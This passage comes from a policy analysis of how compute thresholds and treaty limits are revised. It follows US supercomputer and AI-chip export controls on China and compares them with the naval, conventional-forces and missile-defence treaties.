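The reviews disagreed about what should come next. A Commerce Department committee had examined three other measures, and the auditors found that none would solve the problem of clusters. The Center for Strategic and International Studies thought no measure of performance could work and wanted to end the controls. Supporters of MTOPS replied that an imperfect standard was better than none because it gave companies and officials a common way to classify machines.

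By January 2001, shortly before leaving office, President Clinton had also come to favor ending the controls. He said there was no longer a meaningful standard for them, but he kept them because the 1997 act required it, and he advised the next administration to seek repeal. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against an amendment that would have repealed the act's computer provisions.

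The limit of 190,000 MTOPS stayed in place until the measure changed. In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, who decide by consensus, approved a replacement called adjusted peak performance. It counts only additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long, which are common in scientific and weapons calculations, while MTOPS had also counted other operations. The unit is the weighted teraflop, a trillion of these 64-bit operations per second, adjusted for the type of processor. The United States moved its controls to the new measure in 2006.

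The change made it easier to single out machines built for heavy scientific work. But the new measure was still a rating of theoretical speed, and McLoughlin and Fergusson describe critics who thought it merely replaced one such rating with another. The 1997 act had also written its reporting duties in MTOPS. It allowed the president to change the number but made no provision for changing the unit, so McLoughlin and Fergusson warned that the new measure might need approval from Congress.

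### Law, bargaining or a failing measure?

The longest wait before 2002 was the three and a half years from January 1996 to July 1999. The United States was by then setting its own limits for each tier, so Japan did not cause the wait. The 1997 act did not cause it either, at least not directly, because nearly two years had already passed without a review when Congress adopted it, and the act never stopped the president from raising the civilian licence limit immediately.

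Domestic politics is a better explanation. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers* reports that people had expected a revision since the start of 1999, but the administration put it off to avoid partisan attacks. In May a House committee accused China of exploiting the 1996 rules to improve its nuclear weapons. The administration acted only after months of industry lobbying won over senior Republicans, including Christopher Cox, who had chaired the committee. The Stanford researchers had warned of this and asked for a review every year, but nothing obliged the government to hold one.

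The act measurably delayed revisions to the limits it covered. The fastest eight-processor Pentium computer was rated at 8,983 MTOPS in October 1999, and its successor was due nine months later at 12,251. At that rate of improvement, a limit set to match the latest machine would fall about a fifth behind during a six-month wait. That wait was short compared with the years that passed between reviews. The act had a greater effect by keeping the controls in place after the president had stopped believing in them, because it remained law unless a majority voted to repeal it.

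Bargaining with Japan took about two months in 1993. It took longer in 1995, but the Americans were still arguing among themselves for much of that time. Japan's consent therefore affected the level of the limit more than the speed of revision. But the two governments were allies with similar aims, and one of them could credibly walk away. Rivals who depended on each other's restraint would probably have found it harder to agree on a revision.

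From 1999 the administration revised the limits quickly. The White House promised reviews every six months, although the Defense Department refused to let the limits rise automatically, and in less than three years the civilian limit went from 7,000 to 190,000. By then slow revision was no longer the main problem. The last increase reportedly allowed the sale of a popular server design with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, just as the 1999 limits had allowed the sale of the Pentium. Each new limit allowed the sale of computers that the industry was about to mass-produce, and none restricted buyers who could link smaller machines together.

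## Which baselines have shaped changes to US chip controls on China since 2022?

The United States once needed Japan's agreement to change its supercomputer limits, but it has set its limits on AI chips for China on its own and has revised them many times since 2022. China has no vote on these rules, but it can retaliate, and American officials have sometimes treated access to chips as something to trade. Whether a revision looks generous depends on the baseline each side uses.

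### How the chip score works

Since 2023 the rules have scored chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If the chip can handle numbers of several lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying each speed, in trillions, by the bit length gives the same score, about 15,800. Because halving the bit length doubles the speed, a manufacturer cannot change the score by quoting a speed at lower precision.

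Like MTOPS before it, TPP is a theoretical rating that does not measure how fast data reach the processor. The table therefore also gives each chip's memory bandwidth, in gigabytes per second (GB/s). The figures are rounded.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Sales to China under US rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 5,000 | 2,000 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,800 | 3,350 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
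| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | 4,000 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,000 | 3,200 | Chinese product |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Officials presume refusal |

### The first limits and the chips designed to fit them

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals in key technologies was no longer enough and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. The baseline for this goal was the American frontier. Under a fixed limit on Chinese purchases, the gap would widen whenever American chips improved.

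The limits followed in October and required a licence for any chip that had a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated much like TPP, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified the rule by citing China's use of advanced computing in weapons design, military planning and surveillance, and set a presumption of denial for most licence applications. China's baseline was ordinary trade, and it filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization that December.

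To comply with the text of the rule, Nvidia reduced the speed at which its A100 and H100 exchanged data with other chips to 400 GB/s, and sold the slower versions in China as the A800 and H800. The H800's processing score was more than three times the limit, but it needed no licence because the rule applied only to chips that met both the processing and the data transfer conditions. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

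A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote the limits. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that officials had learned of uncontrolled chips with "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. The bureau dropped the condition about data exchange, so any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needed a licence.

They also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It stops buyers from getting round the limit with many small chips. An A100 has a TPP of about 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.04. If Nvidia cut the design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664 but the same density. Each would need a licence because the rule also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least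 5.92.

The Bureau of Industry and Security judged its October 2023 rules against the capability it had meant to withhold in 2022, so it treated them as a repair to existing policy. For Chinese companies, which had been buying Nvidia's H800 chips legally for months, the rules were a new restriction.

Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. Its TPP was just under 2,400, the threshold at which a lighter control applied to less dense chips, and its density was about 2.9, below another cut-off at 3.2. But the rule did not limit memory bandwidth, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. Fast memory helps a model generate answers quickly, so the H20 was more useful for running models than expected from its TPP.

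### A worldwide rule that lasted four months

The Biden administration's last major revision, the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, extended licensing requirements to most of the world. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it.

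The AI Diffusion Rule used each country's share of the world's compute as its baseline. It gave most countries outside a group of close allies an allocation of 790 million TPP up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule changed little for direct sales to China, but Poland and Switzerland judged it against their previous ability to buy chips without a quota.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that industry and partner governments protested the rule. In May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The administration did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026.

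For those eighteen months, nobody could be sure of the reversion point. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's operations in other countries. The diffusion rule had moved this requirement to another section of the regulations, and Holland & Knight (2026) reported that exporters asked whether it still applied after the decision not to enforce that rule. On 31 May 2026, more than a year after that decision, the bureau confirmed that it did, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

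### The H20, banned and returned

In April 2025 the US government sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or data-exchange bandwidth. The TPP limits in the regulations stayed the same. In July officials told Nvidia that they would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the reversal by describing the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, which compares it with the most advanced American chips. He also connected the reversal to a deal on Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets. Allowing H20 sales was a concession only relative to the ban three months earlier, because China had been free to buy the chip in March.

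Beijing did not treat access to Nvidia's H20 chip as much of a concession. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. They may have been comparing the H20 with better American chips or with Huawei's, or they may have wanted to protect Chinese manufacturers.

### The H200 rule

After a summit with President Xi in late 2025, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. Officials would review applications case by case, without presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s.

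These limits are just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X, which the rule lists as an example alongside the H200. The US similarly set its 1999 supercomputer limits to fit Intel's new processors.

The rule's summary also limits the new policy to chips that were on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. This would exclude later products and anything designed only for China, as the H800 and H20 were. But the condition is missing from the regulatory text, under which applicants only have to report how many units they have shipped to American customers. A company with a newer chip that fits both limits could argue that the chip qualifies.

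A further condition caps each product's total TPP exported to China at half the total TPP shipped to customers for use in the United States since the product went on sale. If Nvidia has delivered a million H200s to customers for use in the United States, it can send up to 500,000 to China. The cap rises only with US sales of the chip, so it levels off as customers there move to newer models.

Exporters must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders, that the buyers are not military, and that an independent American laboratory will test every shipment. The bureau said the conditions were meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. It again used the American frontier as its baseline, but it now seemed satisfied with staying ahead, whereas Sullivan had wanted the largest possible lead.

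Opponents in Washington compared the rule with the near-ban it replaced. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that the arrangement infuriated those who wanted to deprive Chinese laboratories of computing power. It also said the government routed the chips through the United States to collect a 25 per cent tariff.

### How many H200s reached China?

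A licence did not guarantee that chips were delivered. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes records from a House committee of Nvidia and AMD chip approvals between December 2025 and May 2026, with entries labelled "Approved, not shipped". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of the bureau had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

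Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that H200 deliveries were still negligible in July. China, which had its own controls, approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August under case-by-case import licences, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company was thought to have an American allowance of up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the American rule, which still presumes refusal for Chinese companies' facilities abroad.

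Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter ending 25 October. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved by May. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that Kress did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia also left sales of these chips to China out of its forecast for the next quarter, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026).

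### Renting chips abroad

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces Chinese companies' freedom to rent American chips abroad to a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security that its export rules did not cover cloud computing. The bureau confirmed that view in 2014. In 2023 a commenter warned the bureau that Chinese users could avoid the supercomputer controls through cloud services, and the bureau asked the industry for ideas on further regulation.

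The rule that closed this route took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total (about 760 H200s or 330 B200s). As Morrison Foerster explain, the threshold also applies to linked data centres that operate as one, and centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences for most advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the administration sees a high risk that chips will be diverted.

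The Bureau of Industry and Security presented its 2026 rule on remote access as enforcement of existing restrictions. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the aim as stopping companies from using remote computing to circumvent them. The baseline was the ban on shipping the chips to China. By that baseline, Chinese companies that could not buy a chip should not have been able to rent it either. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable.

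China judged the rule against what its leader and Trump had agreed. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the restrictions departed from the "important consensus" between the two heads of state, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry also said they ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

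The commerce ministry had not always used this argument. On 4 June, days after the bureau's guidance on Chinese companies abroad, a journalist asked the ministry about an American move to close "regulatory loopholes" in the chip industry. Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) quotes a reply in which a spokesperson accused Washington of abusing export controls but did not mention the leaders' consensus. If the question was about that guidance, a plausible reason for the difference is that the guidance confirmed an old requirement, while the November rule took away something Chinese companies had been free to do.

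No public text of the truce contains an American promise to leave chip controls alone. Xi may have received a private assurance, or Beijing may believe that any truce rules out major new restrictions. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a dispute over whether the Commerce Department had been too slow to restrict a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Such caution would show concern about Beijing's reaction, but not that Washington had promised anything.

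The Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, estimated that overseas rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

China nevertheless extended its suspension of the metals ban. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told the newspaper that Beijing was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, and that China's response would depend on the damage to Chinese companies. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but could still escalate if the next American move went further.

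### Four baselines for the same chip

The H20 and H200 can each look like a concession or a restriction, depending on the baseline.

| Baseline | H20, returned in July 2025 | H200, from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The US frontier (B200) | Restriction: 7% of its TPP | Restriction: 44% of its TPP |
| What China can make (Ascend 910C) | Small concession: a fifth of its TPP, but faster memory | Concession: a third more TPP and faster memory |
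| What was allowed before | Concession after the April ban; no change from March | Concession: almost seven times the H20's TPP, but the same as the H800's |
| What the leaders are said to have agreed | Linked by Lutnick to the magnets deal | Unclear whether China gave anything in return |

Even "what was allowed before" depends on the starting point. An American official who starts from the H20 can call the H200 a huge concession, while a Chinese official who starts from early 2023 can reply that Washington has only restored the processing performance China could buy then, and has added licences, testing and a tariff.

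Accounts differ on who made the H200 deal. Ya Libnan describes a special licensing agreement negotiated by Washington and Beijing, while Technopolis News credits Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The published rule mentions no Chinese commitment. If Beijing gave nothing in return for the H200, it has less reason to feel cheated when the sales stop.

Comparing single chips also leaves out quantity. Huawei's best chip has five times the H20's TPP, but if Huawei cannot make enough of these chips, H20 shipments still add to what Chinese developers can do. To estimate what a licence is worth to China, a negotiator therefore needs to compare total supply with and without it.

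Two of the baselines shift even when policy doesn't change. The H200's performance relative to the best American chips falls with each new generation, and its lead over Chinese chips would disappear if Huawei's next model raised TPP by a third. A permission granted in January was worth less by August, when the first chips arrived.

### Fast revisions and weak promises

The executive branch can make all these changes quickly because Congress, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempted export controls from the usual rulemaking steps. Most federal agencies have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and wait before the final version takes effect. Parts of the 2022 rule took effect on the day the bureau released it, and the H200 rule took effect on the day it was published. The bureau invited comments on the 2022, 2023 and remote-access rules, but only after issuing them.

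In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security defended this speed by pointing out that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. The 2023 rule gave most companies 30 days' notice, but six days after announcing it, the government told Nvidia that the requirement already applied to its most powerful data-centre chips. Such speed also causes problems for companies, and one commenter complained that the bureau had not seemed ready to advise the public shortly after the 2022 rule came out.

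The same speed makes American permissions hard to rely on. Suppose access to a chip is worth 100 to China if it lasts, but only 40 if Washington withdraws it after Chinese companies have built their systems around it. The offer is worth 94 if the chance of withdrawal is 10 per cent, but only 70 if the chance is 50 per cent. At 70, China would refuse to make a concession it values at 80, and the United States would have to offer more chips to get it.

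Washington banned the H20 and allowed it again within about three months, which gave Chinese buyers good reason to assume a high chance that export permissions would be withdrawn. Easy withdrawal also helps bargaining, because a president may be more willing to allow sales that the government can stop if they prove dangerous. The threat of Chinese retaliation gives some protection to both the permissions and the suspension of the affiliates rule.

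Congress may limit the executive's freedom. By mid-November the House had passed Representative Michael Lawler's bill to extend export controls to remote access. Senators had proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chips, requiring the Commerce Department to track chips, and pressing allies to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers. In early December lawmakers were also considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

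Lawler had argued that existing controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access, which supports the view that the November rule took away a real freedom. If Congress put that restriction into law, a president could no longer trade it away without Congress. Congressional review of licences would also slow the approval of sales to China, but the executive could still stop those sales as quickly as before unless Congress limited the power to revoke licences.

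## How did arms-control treaties cope when their limits no longer fitted?

The United States can change its chip controls quickly because it doesn't need any other government's consent. Governments that sign an arms treaty give up some of that freedom in exchange for firmer promises from each other. Some of these treaties expire, as the US–Russian nuclear treaty New START did in February 2026. Others stay in force while circumstances change, and their members have to revise them, accept the outdated terms or leave.

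Treaties on battleships, conventional weapons in Europe and missile defences all came to have limits that no longer fitted. Each lost a major power that wanted different terms.

### Battleships and the 5:5:3 ratio

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were in a naval race that none of them could comfortably afford. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, invited Britain and Japan to a conference in Washington and proposed that all three stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), scrap the unfinished ones and keep their fleets in the ratio 5:5:3.

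Hughes denied having picked a ratio for Japan. In his instructions to the American ambassador in Tokyo (the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*), he explained that the Americans had only measured the existing fleets, counting the work already done on unfinished ships, which favoured the United States. By this count Japan's fleet was closer to 50 per cent of the American one than to 60, so he considered 60 generous.

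The Japanese delegation put the figure at 70.5 per cent, according to Tadashi Nakatani's article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Naval officers from the three countries then compared their calculations. The State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921) records Hughes telling the French ambassador that the officers found no important difference in the figures. The officers disagreed about whether unfinished ships should count.

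| Measure | Japan's fleet as a share of the American fleet |
|---|---|
| American count, including work done on unfinished ships | Closer to 50% than to 60% |
| Japanese count | 70.5% |
| Washington Treaty | 60% |
| Japan's demand in the mid-1930s | 100% |

The offer of 60 per cent was therefore a gain for Japan by the American count but a loss of about ten points by the Japanese count. The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000. At 70 per cent, Japan would have had 367,500 tons. The difference of 52,500 tons was small, equal to one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty permitted (35,000 tons).

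Japan also had a military reason to want those ten extra points, so even an unbiased Japanese negotiator would have fought for them. Its navy had calculated that it needed 70 per cent of an opponent's strength to win a war in the western Pacific, and the US Navy's assessment was similar.

Tomosaburo Kato, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, accepted 60 per cent in return for concessions on other issues. The Press Association's *The Naval Ratio* reported that December that Japan could keep its new battleship, the Mutsu. The treaty then let the United States finish two more ships and Britain build two new ones. Kato also obtained a freeze on new fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands, which would make it harder for American or British fleets to operate near Japan. The freeze used the status quo on the day of signature as its baseline.

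Britain gave up the most on paper. By the Japanese count, its fleet was almost 50% larger than the American one, yet it accepted equality. Nakatani explains that the British expected to come third if the arms race continued. They judged the offer more against that prospect than against the lead they had at the time.

### Japan asks for parity

Any member of the Washington Treaty could call a conference to reconsider it if a change of circumstances affected that member's security. The United States also had to arrange a conference after eight years to consider technical developments. Amendments needed every member's agreement, but any member could end the treaty for all of them by giving two years' notice, with the end of 1936 as the earliest date.

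A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. *The Ambassador in Japan (Castle) to the Acting Secretary of State*, sent during the talks, relays a newspaper report about Admiral Kanji Kato (a different Kato), the chief of Japan's naval staff. According to the report, the admiral told the prime minister that Japan had gone so far as to "surrender parity" by accepting 70 per cent, so the Americans should make the next concession. Japan had never had parity, and 70 per cent was ten points more than its Washington ratio, but the admiral counted it as a loss of thirty points. That may have been a bargaining tactic, although he was speaking to Japan's own prime minister.

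In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington Treaty. At the next London conference it proposed a "common upper limit", which would let every navy build up to the same size. Norman Davis, who led the American delegation, replied that equal fleets would leave the United States less secure than Japan, because Japan was harder to attack and had less to defend. Davis said in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State* that the United States would not accept any change that lessened its relative security. The United States offered to cut all fleets in proportion, but this would have preserved the ratio that Japan objected to, and Japan left the conference.

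A shift in power does not explain Japan's demand for parity very well. Grew (1934), in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, doubted that Japan could afford to match the American and British fleets, because the army and navy already took about 47 per cent of its budget. But the United States had built fewer ships than the treaty allowed, and Grew thought Japanese planners were counting on that to continue. He expected Japan to compromise once it saw that the Americans were serious. Japan did not compromise, perhaps because its leaders had, as Grew also observed, stirred up public demand for parity and left themselves no way to back down.

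Domestic politics explains Japan's withdrawal from the Washington naval system better than the ratio itself does. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace a growing struggle between the Navy Ministry, which supported the limits, and officers on the naval general staff, who opposed them. In 1921 Tomosaburo Kato could overrule such officers. By 1934 the navy itself was asking for drastic revision, although the ratio for capital ships had not changed. *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan’s 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System* (Fatton, 2017) asks why the government went along with it. Comparison with parity helped opponents present 60 per cent as a humiliation, but they also needed control of policy before they could act on that view.

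### The escalator clause

The 1930 treaty contained an early escalator clause. If a member judged that naval construction by an outside country threatened its security, it could exceed its limits after telling the others, who could then make proportionate increases. Britain used the clause in 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it should have scrapped. The United States did the same "very reluctantly", and Japan kept surplus destroyers and submarines, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936).

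American officials cared more about the procedure than about the submarines. In *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman*, they accepted that Japan alone could judge whether it needed the extra submarines, provided that it invoked the clause. This kept the extra submarines within the treaty's rules, but a member that wanted to hold the limit down had no way to stop the others from exceeding it.

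Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty in London in March 1936. It limited the size of individual ships and their guns, but set no fleet totals because Japan and others had refused to continue the ratios. Davis (1936), in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, told the Senate that the old treaties had failed because they were too rigid and that a more flexible one might last longer.

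The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps, dealt with countries outside it in two ways. One was a 14-inch limit on guns that would rise to 16 inches if any of the Washington powers had not agreed to it by April 1937. Japan declined on 27 March, the foreign secretary told Parliament (Hansard, 1937), so the 16-inch limit applied without another negotiation.

For the size of ships, capped at 35,000 tons, it had a fuller escalator clause. The procedure had four steps:

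1. A country outside the treaty authorises, builds or acquires a ship that breaks the limits.
2. A member tells the others exactly how far it wants to depart from them, and why.
3. The members consult and try to keep the departures as small as possible.
4. After three months each member may depart from the limits, unless they have agreed otherwise.

Members used the clause once, in 1938. That February, Japan refused to tell Britain, France and the United States what it was building. Cordell Hull, by then the American secretary of state, wanted to invoke the clause, but Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a Japanese ship over the limit. Hull therefore treated the secrecy itself as a reason. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he proposed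 telling the other members that, because Japan would not answer, they all had "no alternative" but to accept the reports about its ships.

The United States gave formal notice around the start of April. France said it would not follow unless another European power passed 35,000 tons, according to the Press Association's *Naval Force*. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* reports that, in the consultations, the British argued that even a high limit was better than none, and the French feared that their neighbours would build more without a new ceiling.

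The Americans had at first wanted no ceiling. In May Hull offered the others a choice between a 45,000-ton limit and no limit for anyone. The parties signed a protocol for 45,000 tons on 30 June, three months after the process began. The First Lord of the Admiralty told the Commons that this was higher than Britain had wanted and that Britain would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the time being (Hansard, 1938).

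Romer and Rosenthal's model fits this outcome well. If the talks failed, no limit would apply. The Americans minded that least, so they could choose the new limit. Because of the clause, members did not have to choose between obeying an outdated limit and leaving the treaty, but they had to bargain over the new one.

The suspicions about Japan were correct. In 1937 it had begun building the Yamato, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns. According to the State Department, naval attachés in Tokyo had guessed 50,000 tons. Even under the new limit, members could not have built a ship to match the Yamato. Britain suspended its obligations when war began in September 1939, little more than a year after the protocol.

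### Tanks in Europe after one alliance vanished

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe went out of date even sooner. Twenty-two states signed it in November 1990 as members of two alliances, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. The baseline was equality between the alliances, with each allowed 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991 and the Soviet Union in December, before the treaty came into force.

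In 1992, eight successor states divided the Soviet allowance among themselves. The eastern group's total stayed the same, so NATO had little reason to object. Russia was less happy with the extra limits on the "flanks", the northern and southern edges of the treaty area. Negotiators had included these limits partly to stop the Soviet Union from moving forces out of central Europe and massing them near Norway or Turkey. The limits allowed Russia 1,300 tanks, 1,380 armoured vehicles and 1,680 artillery pieces in a zone that included the North Caucasus.

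Russia asked for relief from the flank limits in 1993, arguing that the Caucasus had become its most unstable region. It went to war in Chechnya the following year and missed the November 1995 deadline for meeting the limits.

In May 1996 the members removed several Russian regions from the flank zone and applied the old numbers to the smaller area that was left. From May 1999, Russia could have up to 1,800 tanks, 3,700 armoured vehicles and 2,400 artillery pieces in the whole of the original zone. Russia got much of what it wanted while Norway and Turkey kept the familiar figures, which may have made the change easier to accept. Russia also had bargaining power because it was already over the limit.

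A bigger mismatch remained because Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had joined NATO in March 1999, but the treaty still counted their allowance of about 3,500 tanks in the eastern group. That November, thirty states signed an adapted treaty in Istanbul. It replaced the group limits with a ceiling for each country's own forces and another for all forces on its territory, including foreign troops.

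The adapted treaty needed ratification by all thirty parties. At the same summit, Russia had promised to remove troops and equipment from Georgia and Moldova, and NATO governments declined to ratify the treaty until Russia had done so. Only Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine completed domestic approval.

Although the treaty provided only for withdrawal, Russia suspended its participation in December 2007 and stopped supplying data and accepting inspections. It withdrew in November 2023, during its full-scale war in Ukraine, and NATO members suspended their participation the same day.

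Shifting power explains why the limits stopped fitting, but the negotiated replacement never came into force mainly because NATO governments, rather than their parliaments, held back ratification as leverage over Russian troops in two other countries. These governments could wait because the 1990 treaty stayed in force in the meantime, including the flank limits that Russia most wanted to escape. They lost that leverage when Russia decided it could do without either version of the treaty.

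Different reference points probably added to the resentment over the flank limits. Russian officials complained that the limits restricted where Russia could put troops on its own territory, while Norway and Turkey saw them as protection they already had. But the countries' interests also conflicted, and we cannot tell from the record how much each factor contributed.

### Missile defences and a line that technology blurred

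The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972. It was meant to keep each country vulnerable to the other's long-range nuclear missiles, so that neither could attack first and expect to survive the retaliation. From 1974, each side could defend one site with up to 100 interceptors.

The ABM Treaty left both sides free to build defences against shorter-range missiles. Article VI only forbade them to give such systems the ability to counter "strategic ballistic missiles", or to test them "in an ABM mode". It set no speed or range at which a permitted defence became a forbidden one. This mattered little while the two kinds of system had very different capabilities. After Iraq fired Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, the United States began to develop faster interceptors that might also stop some long-range missiles.

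The Clinton administration asked Russia in 1993 to agree on a dividing line. They signed two demarcation agreements in September 1997, along with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine:

- **Slower interceptors**, up to 3 kilometres per second, were legal if neither side tested them against a target that flew faster than 5 kilometres per second or had a range of more than 3,500 kilometres.
- **Faster interceptors** had the same limits on test targets, and neither side could base them in space. The agreement did not settle whether a particular system was legal. Each government would judge its own systems and discuss any concerns.

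The limit on targets was a proxy, much like a compute threshold. Negotiators could not measure how an interceptor would perform in a war, so they relied on what each side had demonstrated in tests. After four years of talks, they had a clear answer for the slower systems but not for the harder cases.

The agreements never took effect. As a condition of approving the European flank changes in May 1997, the Senate had already demanded a vote on a related document that would have made four former Soviet states parties to the missile-defence treaty in place of the Soviet Union. Many Republicans wanted to end that treaty, and more parties would have meant more vetoes over any later amendment. Clinton never submitted the package to the Senate. Russia's parliament approved it in 2000 but made START II, a nuclear arms reduction treaty, conditional on American approval of the package, so START II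 never took effect either.

By the late 1990s, the United States wanted to defend its whole territory against a small missile attack. North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998, and in 1999 Congress made national missile defence official policy. The Clinton administration proposed amending the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to allow 100 interceptors in Alaska. The treaty already permitted that number at the missile fields in North Dakota, but Russia rejected the amendment. Russian officials may have been attached to the existing terms, but they also had reason to fear that a nationwide system would grow once it was built.

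President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002. President Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security.

The difficulty of domestic ratification best explains why the 1997 demarcation agreements failed. The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty had more to do with Russia's weakness and threats from countries outside the treaty. Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been, so American leaders expected few consequences from leaving, and they were now worried about North Korea, which had never joined. Ratifying the 1997 agreements would probably not have saved the treaty, because they dealt with defences against shorter-range missiles and Bush wanted a national missile defence. An escalator clause might have allowed a limited defence against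 North Korea, but Russia would have had to accept the clause in advance, and the same interceptors could also have been aimed at Russian missiles.

### Why compute would be harder

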